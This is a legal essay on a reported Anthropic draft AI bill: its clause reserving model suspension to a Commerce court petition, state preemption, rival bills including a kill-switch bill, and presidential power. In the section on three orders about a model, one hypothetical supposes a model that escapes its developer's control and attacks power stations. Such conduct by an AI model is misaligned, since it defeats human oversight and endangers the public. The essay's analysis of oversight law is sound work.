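In a coherent position between these two, the clause would stop officials from ordering a model's withdrawal because of its general dangers, but leave them free to control exports, enforce sanctions and choose their suppliers. This may be what Anthropic had in mind. Only a court could then take a model away from the American public for safety reasons. But the clause would have to list the powers it leaves alone, and it would still allow an export order that in practice shuts down the whole service.

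The critics' strongest claim also depends on whether the clause limits existing federal powers. Hashim writes that the draft arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. If Cimino's description were accurate for every federal power, the federal government would keep all its current powers and gain a new procedure, so Hashim's claim would be true only of the states. If the clause means what its reported words suggest, the claim is also true of any federal department outside Commerce that has a usable power now.

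If Congress enacted the clause, courts would give Cimino's explanation of it little weight. Courts start with a statute's text. Some judges also consult committee reports and sponsors' statements, but Cimino's explanation is a social-media post by a company's lobbyist. Members of Congress who agree with Cimino's reading would need to write it into the bill.

The clause also goes beyond what Anthropic proposed earlier in the year in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the framework that the draft was meant to put into legal language. The framework calls for a government power to block deployments that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", and for safeguards to prevent misuse of "that power". Requiring a court's approval is such a safeguard because it controls how Commerce uses the new power, but barring other departments from using older powers is a separate idea. The draft also requires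 an imminent risk instead of a significant one, which makes the new power harder to use while the clause removes the alternatives.

Anthropic has promised changes, but those it has described mostly concern the states. Cimino said in October that the company would revise its language on preemption. He accepted that too strict a standard for blocking could leave the power unused in a real emergency, and offered to keep talking. On 7 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said some congressional offices had asked for language, his team had gone beyond its task and produced a complete document, and he had not read it himself. He called the document's preemption language too broad and said the company's position on regulation had not changed.

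The reported admission concerns the division of power between Washington and the states, not the clause that limits other federal departments. Amodei may well have meant to include that clause among the mistakes, since people often use "preemption" loosely for any provision that overrides other authorities. But Anthropic could greatly narrow its preemption language and leave the federal clause untouched, and by early December it had not publicly said whether it would change both. Amodei said he would take part in the lobbying himself in the coming months.

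### State legislatures, state courts and private lawsuits

Anthropic's draft would displace state rules on safety disclosure, incident reporting and the evaluation of frontier models. The main examples of these rules are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. States would keep their laws on children, privacy, consumer protection and how companies use AI. Cimino says the draft also preserves whistleblower laws and common-law liability, and that it favours state powers wherever the language is ambiguous.

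The draft would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Hashim notes that the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill at the time, had no such bar. Displacing SB 53 alone would not have this effect, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose information. A judge who orders a company to stop usually applies a much older and more general law, such as nuisance or unfair competition. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model's development.

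A lawsuit filed on 12 November, four weeks after the leak, makes a good test. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, 2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

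Anthropic's draft would probably defeat that request, because the nonprofits want a court to stop development under state law on the grounds of catastrophic risk. They could answer that a law against unfair business practices protects consumers, that the draft preserves such laws, and that courts should resolve any doubt in the state's favour. That argument is respectable, but a court would probably reject it. Almost any suit about a dangerous product can be framed as a consumer-protection claim, so an exception that broad would leave little of the bar on suspensions.

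The nonprofits might do better with a smaller request. They could claim that a company had misled the public about its safety testing and ask the court to order the company to correct its statements, which would not require suspending a model. Someone injured by a model could also sue for damages. Damages may encourage a company to be careful, and the prospect of a very large award might even lead it to withdraw a model voluntarily. But damages come after the injury and are of little use against a danger that could bankrupt the company or kill the people who would have sued.

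The nonprofits also could not use the new federal procedure, because only Commerce can petition. If the department thought a model was safe, or was reluctant to confront its developer, a private group or a state attorney general could not petition in its place. A new statute could also affect a pending lawsuit, because a court deciding whether to order a company to stop doing something in future generally applies the law in force when it rules.

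Cimino compared the draft's preemption with federal law on nuclear safety and on high-risk medical devices. The two lead to nearly opposite results for injured people. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed a jury to award punitive damages under state law over plutonium contamination, even though states may not regulate nuclear safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), it held that federal approval of a high-risk device blocks most state-law claims that the device was unsafe. The nuclear example is closer, since Cimino says the draft preserves common-law liability.

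Nuclear law also shows how a state can get around a bar that applies only to laws passed for certain reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld a California moratorium on new nuclear plants because the state had justified it by the economic problems of storing waste rather than the danger of radiation. A state legislature that wanted to stop a frontier model could similarly cite its electricity use or the jobs it threatened, without mentioning catastrophic risk. The companies would then have to persuade a court that the stated reason was a pretext. A bar on suspension for any reason would avoid that problem, but it would also protect companies from state laws that have nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

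Anthropic's promised revision would help the states in two areas. Cimino said that the company wants them to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in "regulating a lab's capacity to shut down a model". The power to regulate that capacity would let a state require every frontier developer to install a working off switch, but the state could not order a developer to use it unless the revision also removed the bar on suspensions.

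### The rival bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as the frontier-oversight core of their earlier 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The July version would have displaced state frontier-AI laws in much the same way as Anthropic's draft. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is no longer a formal partner, though she says they are still talking.

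By early December the revised bill had two competitors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department, create a system to evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws.

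| Proposal | How the government could stop a model | Effect on the states | Reported limit on other federal powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic's draft** | Commerce petitions a court, which can order an initial 45-day suspension | Displaces state frontier-safety rules and bars suspensions for catastrophic risk | No other department, agency or officer may suspend a model |
| **FRONTIER Act, as revised** | The government may block a dangerous model after a system of independent evaluation is in place | Stronger state laws stay in force | None |
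| **MONITOR Act** | A developer needs federal approval before it releases an advanced model | Stronger state laws stay in force | None |
| **SAFE AI Act draft** | The Commerce Secretary may block a release and issue emergency halting orders | Stronger state laws stay in force | None |

The last column's entries for the three rival bills are inferences. Hashim and colleagues mention no limit on existing federal powers in any of them, and such a limit would be a surprising omission from a comparison that covers both blocking powers and preemption. Each bill probably either preserves the existing powers expressly or does not address them. Either way, Commerce could probably keep using export controls, though a company would have more room to argue otherwise if the bill did not address them.

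Under all three bills, the department that sent the June letter would also hold the new blocking power. A Secretary who disliked the new procedure could use the export regulations instead, and would have more reason to do so if the procedure were demanding. The SAFE draft would let the Secretary issue emergency halting orders, so export law would be little faster. Anthropic's draft would require the Secretary to satisfy a judge who gave the department no deference, which would be a much stronger reason to use another power. Developers who want a demanding procedure therefore also want it to be exclusive, since it does little for them if the Secretary can avoid it.

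The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. A licence under one statute ordinarily gives no protection from another, although companies tend to think of a licence as permission to go ahead. A developer could receive approval for a model from the new regulator and, a week later, an export letter about the same model from another office in the same department. If Congress wants approval to settle the matter, the bill has to provide for that, perhaps by barring other officials from restricting an approved model unless they have new evidence. This would be a much narrower exclusive-authority clause than Anthropic's, because it would protect only models that the government had already examined.

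The SAFE draft would involve the government most deeply in a developer's operations. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, could limit how quickly a developer increased its models' capabilities. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it prohibit fully automated AI research. An order to slow down is not clearly an order to suspend anything. If Congress combined these powers with the clause from Anthropic's draft, another department could perhaps set its own limit on the pace of development without violating the clause, as long as it never ordered the company to stop.

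The AI Kill Switch Act, by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut down their models, and to cut off accounts, users or patterns of activity that put a model's integrity at risk (Faegre Drinker, 2026). A company that used one of these capabilities would have to report it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. As Faegre Drinker describes it, the bill does not give officials the power to use these capabilities themselves.

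Even so, the Kill Switch Act could make the older powers more effective. The government would find it easier to enforce an order against a company that had a tested way of shutting down its model. Being able to cut off particular accounts might also have allowed a narrower response in June, though only if Anthropic had known which accounts belonged to foreign nationals. An exclusive-authority clause would not interfere with any of this, because a company that shuts down its own model is not acting under a federal order. The clause would matter only if the Secretary of Homeland Security received a report, thought the company had restored the model too soon, and wanted to order it offline again. Under Anthropic's clause, the Secretary would have to ask Commerce to go to court.

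If an exclusive-authority clause took effect when the President signed the bill, other departments would lose their powers before the replacement system was working. Under the SAFE draft, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Anthropic's system would also need time, because evaluators would have to register and complete their first assessments before Commerce could expect any reports. A drafter can avoid this gap by delaying the clause until Commerce is ready to bring its first petition.

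## Can Congress stop the President from using another route?

Congress can probably stop the President from using another route for most orders about a commercial AI model. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade at home and with other countries, and it gives the President very little power of his own over either. Congress has less power to restrict an order that concerns one of the few subjects that belong to the President alone, such as commanding troops in battle or recognising foreign governments.

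A President who wanted to avoid an exclusive-authority clause could argue that an older statute still let him act, and a court would then have to decide how the two statutes fit together. He could also argue that Congress had no power to stop him, and the leading case on that argument arose from a strike.

### Truman and the steel mills

In the spring of 1952, during the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on 9 April. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and wrote again twelve days later, but Congress took no action. The companies sued Sawyer and won in the district court on 30 April. On 2 June the Supreme Court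 ruled for them 6–3, and Truman gave the mills back.

In the opinion of the Court, reproduced by FindLaw, Justice Hugo Black reasoned that the President's order needed a basis in either an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes let the President seize property on certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. It described the procedure in one of them as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. A President who skipped the court petition in an AI statute would presumably make a similar argument. As for the Constitution, Black did not accept that command of the armed forces included a power to take private property to keep a labour dispute from stopping production.

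No statute had expressly forbidden Truman to seize the steel mills, but Justice Felix Frankfurter thought Congress had withheld the power "as though it had said so in so many words". Congress had passed at least sixteen seizure laws since 1916, each with limits, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Frankfurter also thought nobody could contend that Truman would have had the power if Congress had explicitly denied it. An exclusive-authority clause is an explicit denial, so a frontier developer would start from a better position than the steel companies did.

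Lawyers now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. The opinion sorts presidential acts by what Congress has done about them, a scheme Jackson called somewhat over-simplified.

- **Congress has authorised the act.** The President has all his own powers plus everything that Congress can delegate, and a challenger will probably lose.
- **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The President must rely on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may share authority. Jackson expected events to matter more than legal theory here.
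- **The act is incompatible with the will of Congress.** The President's power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the same subject.

When a President acts against a statute, his power is at its lowest ebb, and he will find it very hard to win in court. Even if he has some power over the subject, a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress may not control it. If Congress has no AI statute at all, a President who orders a model offline on his own authority can at least argue that Congress hasn't forbidden it, but an exclusive-authority clause takes that argument away.

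Jackson would have given the President the widest latitude to command the armed forces "against the outside world", but no such latitude when he turned that power inward because of an economic dispute. Truman was not, in Jackson's phrase, "Commander in Chief of the country, its industries and its inhabitants." Most AI orders concern a product that an American company sells to civilians at home and foreigners abroad, so it is not always obvious whether the President is using the power inward or against the outside world.

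### The surveillance clause

Congress has already written a clause like this, and a President has acted outside it. The *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, or FISA, generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it intercepts communications in the United States to gather foreign intelligence. The act made its own procedures and those of the criminal wiretapping law "the exclusive means" of conducting electronic surveillance. This exclusivity clause replaced an older savings clause, under which the wiretapping law did not limit the President's constitutional power to collect foreign intelligence.

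The legislators who settled the final text knew that the clause might exceed Congress's power. In their report, they accepted that it "does not foreclose a different decision by the Supreme Court", and said they meant courts to apply Jackson's lowest-ebb test. They also included a wartime exception, still in the U.S. Code, that lets the President authorise surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after Congress declares war, so that Congress has time to consider amending the act.

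Soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency to intercept, without FISA orders, communications into and out of the United States involving people linked to al-Qaeda. The press revealed the programme in December 2005, and a month later the Department of Justice defended it in *Legal Authorities Supporting the Activities of the National Security Agency* (2006). To avoid revealing details, the department assumed that the programme was "electronic surveillance" as FISA defines it, so it had to explain why the exclusivity clause did not apply.

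The department mainly argued that Congress had authorised the programme. A week after the attacks, a joint resolution had allowed the President to use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those responsible, and the department said this included intercepting the enemy's messages, as armies at war have always done. FISA's penalty section forbade surveillance "except as authorized by statute", and the department argued that the resolution was such a statute. On this view, the exclusivity clause only listed the statutes that existed in 1978. It could not stop a later Congress from authorising surveillance in another statute, because one Congress cannot bind the next. The department therefore placed Bush's power at its height rather than at its lowest ebb.

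The department was right that a later Congress may override an earlier one, but it also had to show that Congress had done so. The force resolution does not mention surveillance. In FISA, Congress had already allowed fifteen days of surveillance without a court order after a formal declaration of war, and it would be odd if a general resolution gave the President unlimited time. The department replied that the fifteen-day section covered only declared wars, the last of which was the Second World War, and that a resolution authorising force usually goes into more detail than a declaration. That explains why the section might not apply, but it does not show that Congress let the President ignore FISA when it authorised force. The Congressional Research Service wrote in *Presidential Authority to Conduct Warrantless Electronic Surveillance to Gather Foreign Intelligence Information* that the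 administration read the resolution as authorising virtually any action reasonably calculated to prevent a terrorist attack.

The Department of Justice also had a precedent from 2004, when the Supreme Court read the same resolution to permit the military detention of an American citizen, although a statute forbade detaining citizens "except pursuant to an Act of Congress". A group of law professors replied that the detention statute, unlike FISA, did not set up an exclusive procedure. Their distinction seems sound, because a ban that any act of Congress can lift is much easier to satisfy than a clause that names the permitted procedures.

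If those arguments failed, the department asked courts to resolve any ambiguity in the President's favour to avoid a constitutional question. As a last resort, it argued that FISA was unconstitutional as applied to surveillance of an enemy that had already struck the United States. It had some support from a FISA appeals court, which recognised in 2002 that the President had surveillance powers of his own. No court has recognised a similar presidential power to take software off the market.

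The lawsuits over the programme never settled whether the President could override the exclusivity clause, because both appeals courts ruled on other grounds. In 2006 a federal judge in Detroit held the programme unlawful, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs, who included journalists and lawyers, could not show that anyone had listened to them. In 2010 a judge in San Francisco held the government liable to two lawyers who represented an Islamic charity. Another appeals court reversed that ruling two years later because Congress had not allowed that kind of suit against the United States.

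The clause may still have had some effect. In January 2007 the administration announced that a FISA court judge had approved the surveillance and that the President would let his own authorisation lapse. By then the programme had run for more than five years.

In July 2008 Congress rewrote the rule to answer the department's main argument. Under the new section, only "an express statutory authorization" for surveillance can add another exclusive means, so a general resolution to use force would no longer be enough. The amendment could not overcome the claim that FISA was unconstitutional, because Congress cannot enlarge its constitutional powers by drafting a statute more carefully. The section was still in FISA as amended through April 2024.

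FISA's clause is also limited by the act's definitions. The 1978 text exempts the collection of foreign communications by any means other than "electronic surveillance", which the act defines in detail. Legislators were still trying to work out the limits in 2021, when Senator Ron Wyden asked for a legal memorandum on the provision, the Congressional Research Service's *Analysis of 18 U.S.C. § 2511(2)(f)* (2021). A clause about "suspending" a model would have the same weakness, because it would not cover actions outside the statute's definition of that word.

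### One President who lost and one who won

In June 2006, five months after the Justice Department published its defence, the Supreme Court rejected a similar use of the force resolution. Salim Hamdan, a Yemeni who had worked as Osama bin Laden's driver, was facing trial at Guantánamo Bay before a military commission that President Bush had created by order. Congress had required the rules of military commissions to match those of ordinary courts-martial as far as practicable, but this commission's rules departed from them. For example, the accused could be kept out of the room while prosecutors presented evidence against him.

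In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*, the Court held 5–3 that the commission was unlawful. It found nothing in the force resolution to suggest that Congress meant to change the existing limits on military trials. It also said that even if the President could create commissions on his own, he could not disregard limits Congress had set under its own war powers. The government had not argued otherwise. Bush then went to Congress, which passed a new military commissions statute that October.

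*Hamdan* is strong evidence that a statute can bind a President during an armed conflict, but it does not show that Congress can control everything he does in one. Hamdan was a prisoner awaiting trial far from any battlefield, and the Constitution expressly lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. The case gives less support to a statute that dictates battlefield tactics, such as which hill a general must attack.

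A President did prevail over a statute in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015). Congress passed a law in 2002 that let American citizens born in Jerusalem have "Israel" recorded as their place of birth in their passports. The United States did not then recognise any country's sovereignty over the city, and the State Department refused to follow the law. The parents of Menachem Zivotofsky, who was born there that year, sued on his behalf.

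The Court put the refusal in Jackson's "lowest ebb" category, where presidential power is weakest, but upheld it. It held that the President alone may recognise foreign states and their territory, and that Congress could not make him contradict his position in an official document. Chief Justice John Roberts, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before accepted a President's direct defiance of a statute in foreign affairs.

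The government had also asked the justices to hold that the President has exclusive power over diplomatic relations in general. They declined, noting that Congress has substantial powers over foreign affairs, including the regulation of foreign trade. *Zivotofsky* therefore helps a President much more when he can name a specific power that belongs only to him than when he can say only that an order relates to other countries.

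### Three orders about a model

Suppose Congress has enacted a clause that expressly binds the President and allows the government to stop a frontier model only by petitioning a court. Without first going to court, the President directs the Commerce Secretary to order a developer to withdraw its model from American customers because it might help someone build a biological weapon.

This order looks very much like Truman's. It directs a private company's use of its property, on national security grounds, in a way that Congress has ruled out. Congress plainly has power over a product sold nationwide, and it is hard to name a presidential power that covers a recall, so the developer should win.

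The President would have a better argument if an attack were already under way. Since the Civil War, the Supreme Court has accepted that he may respond to a sudden attack without waiting for Congress. If a foreign army were using the model to shut down power stations, or the model had escaped its developer's control and was doing the same, a court might well tolerate an order that lasted hours or days. Frankfurter left open whether a President could make a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it, but he was discussing a case in which Congress had not explicitly refused the power. Most safety concerns about AI models, however, are about possible future misuse rather than an attack.

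Suppose the country is in an armed conflict and the President orders the army to seize a developer's data centre in Virginia. If he wants to run the model for military planning, a clause about suspending models might not apply, because he would be keeping the model in use. If the clause also forbids seizures, *Youngstown* is again the closest case. Black accepted that the "theater of war" might be an expanding idea, but he would not extend it to American factories that supplied the troops. A data centre that serves the army from Virginia is in much the same position.

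The older case of *Little v. Barreme* (1804) supports the same conclusion. During an undeclared naval war with France in the 1790s, Congress let the navy stop American ships sailing to French ports. The President's instructions told captains to stop ships sailing from them too. Captain George Little seized a vessel on its way from a French port, and the Supreme Court held him personally liable for the damage because the instructions could not make lawful a seizure that went beyond what Congress had allowed. If that limit applied to a ship at sea during actual fighting, it is hard to see why it would protect a computer in the United States any less.

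The result changes if soldiers capture an enemy's server abroad and find a copy of the model running on it. No court would expect them to wait for a petition in Washington before switching it off. A court could allow them to act by reading the clause to cover only orders to developers. If the text did not allow that reading, the court would probably hold that Congress had interfered with the command of troops in battle.

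A refusal to share a model abroad is the hardest of these orders to classify, because much depends on who is refusing. If an ally asks for a model that the US military holds, the President may decline as a matter of diplomacy, and a clause about orders to developers would not affect him. If he orders a private company to turn away foreign customers, as the June order did, he is regulating foreign trade, which the Constitution gives to Congress. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests IEEPA, another statute, as a possible basis for the June order besides export law. It does not suggest that the President could have acted without a statute.

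*United States v. Guy W. Capps, Inc.* (1953) supports this view. In 1948 Congress set out a procedure for restricting farm imports, which began with an investigation by the Tariff Commission. The Truman administration skipped the investigation and instead made an agreement with Canada to limit potato shipments. A federal appeals court refused to enforce the agreement, partly because the President had avoided the procedure Congress had prescribed. The Supreme Court affirmed the result on other grounds, so the appeals court's reasoning has limited authority. But the case is unusually close to the problem here, and Truman lost even though he had dealt directly with a foreign government.

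The government would respond by citing *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936), in which the Supreme Court described the President's power in foreign affairs very broadly. But Congress had authorised the arms embargo in that case, and in *Zivotofsky* the Court declined to treat the broad language as settled law. A clearly worded clause would probably bind the President on exports too, though I expect a court would try hard to avoid ruling so, perhaps by reading "suspend" to exclude an export restriction.

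### Naming the President

Courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bind the President when a statute does not mention him. The usual authority is *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), which held that the President is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. In the 1990 census, the Commerce Department had counted federal employees serving overseas, mostly soldiers, as residents of their home states. Massachusetts sued because this moved one of its House seats to Washington state.

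The act's definition of an agency neither includes nor excludes the President, who sends the final census figures to Congress. The Supreme Court held that this silence was not enough to subject him to the act. Out of respect for the President's constitutional position, the Court would require an express statement from Congress before reviewing his performance of a statutory duty for abuse of discretion.

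A court could limit *Franklin* to that act, but the executive branch's lawyers read the principle more broadly. The Office of Legal Counsel has advised that a statute which does not expressly mention the President should not apply to him if it might conflict with his constitutional powers. In November 2001, John Yoo, a lawyer in that office, applied such a rule to FISA. He advised that Congress had not clearly stated in FISA that it meant to restrict the President's power to conduct warrantless national security searches, even though the statute contained an exclusivity clause.

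Yoo's reading was weak, because the surrounding text showed that Congress meant to bind the President. Congress would have had little reason to give him fifteen days of surveillance without a court order in wartime if the act did not bind him the rest of the time. But the exclusivity clause itself provides only that certain procedures are the exclusive means, without specifying whom it binds.

The clause in Anthropic's draft would be more vulnerable to this argument, because nothing reported from the rest of the text serves the same purpose as FISA's wartime exception. A President could say that he is not a "department, agency, or officer", though lawyers have long disagreed about whether the President is an "officer". If he held a power under IEEPA, he might add that an official carrying out his order was using the President's power, not the department's.

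Congress could answer both arguments by writing that the clause binds the President and anyone who acts under a power he has delegated. But a court could then no longer save the clause by reading it narrowly, and would have to strike down any application that reached a power belonging to the President alone. An exception for military operations against an enemy would remove most of that risk. A short wartime exemption like FISA's might do the same, although Congress would need to say whether it begins only with a declaration of war or also with a resolution authorising force.

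### The President's control over officials

Some lawyers object to exclusive-authority clauses on a different ground. They hold that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to control every official who exercises it. Supporters of this view, often called the unitary executive theory, won an important victory seventeen days after the June order.

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. A statute let him remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he did not accuse her of any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the restriction was unconstitutional. Roberts wrote for the majority that commissioners who make binding rules, decide cases and sue companies are using the President's power, so he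 must be free to dismiss them. The Court overruled what remained of a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect commissioners from removal.

Roberts wrote that Congress cannot restrict the President's powers to remove officials, grant pardons, veto bills and recognise foreign states. For the recognition power he cited *Zivotofsky*, a decision from which he had dissented. A lawyer for the President could try to extend the list by arguing that deciding how to deal with a dangerous model is an executive task, and that Congress may not limit the President to one option.

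I think that argument confuses control over officials with the powers those officials hold. In the majority's view, the President's power to dismiss a subordinate comes from the Constitution, but the power to halt a commercial product comes from a statute, and Congress can decline to grant it, take it back or attach a procedure to it. The majority did not suggest otherwise. Near the end of the opinion, Roberts wrote that the President is "not all powerful", citing *Youngstown* among other cases.

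The same distinction appears in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service. The report notes that Congress may still reclaim powers from agencies or divide them up differently, and that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's authority to set general procedures for how agencies use their powers. An exclusive-authority clause does some of both, since it withdraws powers from most officials and prescribes a procedure for one.

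*Slaughter* matters more to the question of who holds the exclusive power. If the Commerce Secretary holds it, *Slaughter* changes little, because the President could already dismiss Cabinet members at will. He can tell the Secretary to petition against one company and not its rival, and he can replace a Secretary who refuses. The clause limits the means the government may use, but the choice of target remains just as political.

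Congress might therefore want to give the power to an independent AI commission, but after *Slaughter* it probably could not protect the commissioners from dismissal. On the same day, the Court upheld such protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, but it relied on the distinct history of central banking, and an AI regulator has no comparable history. In earlier cases the Court has struck down the protection and left the rest of the statute in force. If it did that here, the exclusive power Congress meant for independent experts would belong to commissioners the President could dismiss at will.

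The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could restrain such a commission in other ways, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority. Those rules carry an extra risk when the commission's power is exclusive. If the Senate refused to confirm enough members for a quorum, the commission could not act against a dangerous model, and the exclusive-authority clause would bar anyone else from doing so.

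A bill that gives private evaluators a role could also be open to challenge. The majority in *Slaughter* placed the decision to sue at the core of executive power and held that Congress may not separate it from the executive branch. A bill may safely require Commerce to consider an evaluator's report, and a judge may refuse the petition. But if Commerce needed a private evaluator's agreement before it could file a petition, the President could argue that someone he can neither appoint nor dismiss was controlling when the government goes to court. The descriptions of Anthropic's draft do not make clear whether it would require that agreement.

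*Slaughter* may also strengthen the practical case for a clause. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, warned in a separate opinion that a President can now coordinate the powers of agencies that used to act separately. He wrote that a company that is out of favour might survive one agency's investigation, only to face a hostile rule from another. AI developers have the same worry about export controls, purchasing rules and consumer-protection orders, so a clause that closed several of those routes at once would be more useful to them now than before the decision.

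Such a clause could be hard to enact. Gorsuch expected that a President would veto a bill that reduced his regulatory power, and Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. A President might accept the limit in return for a new power to block models, particularly if he doubted that his existing powers would survive in court. The limit would then bind his successors until Congress changed the law.

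## How do courts choose between two federal statutes that conflict?

Courts try hard to read two statutes so that both can apply. If that is impossible, the newer one usually prevails, but only on the point where they conflict. This approach favours an official who relies on an older power, because a developer has to show that the new exclusive-authority clause took that power away, and a vague clause may not be enough. Courts would probably decide most disputes over such a clause under these rules rather than under the Constitution, because they normally settle a case by interpreting statutes if they can.

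### The presumption against implied repeal

Congress can repeal a law expressly, by naming it and striking it out. An implied repeal happens when a later statute cancels part of an earlier one without naming it. Courts accept an implied repeal only if the statutes conflict so directly that nobody could apply both, or if the later one covers the whole subject and Congress clearly meant it as a substitute.

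In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court showed how reluctant it is to find that two statutes conflict. A 1934 statute gave qualified Indians a preference for jobs in the Bureau of Indian Affairs. In 1972 Congress banned racial discrimination in most federal employment. Non-Indian employees of the bureau argued that the ban had cancelled the preference, and a lower court agreed.

The justices unanimously reversed. Congress had kept similar exemptions for private employers near reservations, and three months after the ban it had passed two new preferences for Indians. The Court held that without some positive sign that Congress intended a repeal, a judge may find one only if the statutes are "irreconcilable". Many people would have thought these two statutes were, yet the Court reconciled them. A judge applying the same test would have little trouble reconciling a new court procedure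 for blocking models with an older power to license exports.

The Court applied the presumption again in *Epic Systems Corp. v. Lewis* (2018). Employees who had agreed to settle disputes with their employers through individual arbitration wanted to sue as a group. They argued that a 1935 labour statute, which protects workers who act together, overrode the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925. The Court ruled against them 5–4. Justice Gorsuch wrote that Congress can be expected to "specifically address" an older law when it wants to suspend that law's normal operation (quoted in Pace Law Library's *Supreme Court Upholds Arbitration and Class Action Waivers in Employment Contracts*). This comes close to a clear-statement rule, under which courts will not give a statute a certain effect unless Congress stated it plainly.

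An exclusive-authority clause has a stronger claim to override older laws than either the 1972 ban or the labour law, because neither of those later statutes mentioned competing federal laws. If Congress writes that no officer may suspend a model "by any other means", those words contradict every older power to suspend one. The presumption would then mainly affect which older powers a court decides the clause cancels. A judge could accept that Congress had cancelled some of them and still doubt that it had cancelled the one in dispute.

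### Specific and general statutes

*Mancari* also contains the usual statement of the rule that a general statute does not override a specific one, "regardless of the priority of enactment", unless Congress clearly intended it to. The narrow hiring preference therefore survived the broad ban that came 38 years later. The reasoning is that legislators who write a broad rule may not have thought about every narrow one already in force.

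Both sides could use this rule in a dispute over a model, because each statute is narrower than the other in one respect. The developer would argue that the new act covers only frontier models, while export law covers everything from machine tools to software. The government would reply that the new act covers models in general, while its export order dealt with particular foreign users.

The rule helps more when an order clearly falls within the subject of one statute. If the Secretary relies on a broadly worded statute to withdraw a model from American customers, the AI act is the more specific law. If he stops a developer from sending a model's weights to a foreign military laboratory, export law is the stronger candidate. The June order fell between these cases because it restricted foreigners' access to a product on general sale.

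### "Notwithstanding any other provision of law"

Drafters often try to settle in advance which statute prevails by opening a provision with "notwithstanding any other provision of law". In *Cisneros v. Alpine Ridge Group* (1993), a dispute over housing contracts, the Supreme Court treated such wording as a clear signal that a provision overrides others that conflict with it. In *NLRB v. SW General* (2017), it explained that the word "notwithstanding" shows which provision prevails in a conflict, so the wording matters only if the provisions do conflict.

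Suppose an AI act provides that "notwithstanding any other provision of law, the Secretary may petition a district court to suspend a frontier model". The "notwithstanding" phrase does almost nothing for the developer, because it overrides laws that would block the petition, and an older power to act without a petition does not block one. The phrase helps the developer only if it introduces a prohibition, such as "no officer may suspend a frontier model except by petition".

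Even then, a judge may doubt that Congress meant "any other provision" literally. On a literal reading, the clause might stop the FBI from seizing a developer's servers with a warrant in a fraud case. A drafter can reduce that doubt by naming the main statutes the clause overrides, which also meets the expectation in *Epic Systems*. But the government could then argue that Congress deliberately left out any statute not on the list, so the drafter needs to state that the list is not complete. If the older statute has its own "notwithstanding" phrase, the court has to fall back on the other rules.

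### The gas trader and the two regulators

A court has already decided what happens when one federal agency has exclusive power over a subject and another agency acts anyway. Brian Hunter traded natural gas futures, which are contracts to buy or sell gas at a later date for a price fixed now, at the hedge fund Amaranth. In February, March and April 2006, his sales made up 14.4% to 19.4% of the market's volume during the short periods that determine the settlement price. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) said that these sales pushed the price down and that Hunter profited because he had bet on a fall.

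The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, sued Hunter on 25 July 2007. FERC, which regulates much of the trade in physical gas, opened its own case the next day and eventually fined him $30 million. FERC relied on a 2005 statute that let it punish manipulation "in connection with" gas sales. Hunter relied on a 1974 statute that gave the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures trading on exchanges, and the CFTC joined the case on his side.

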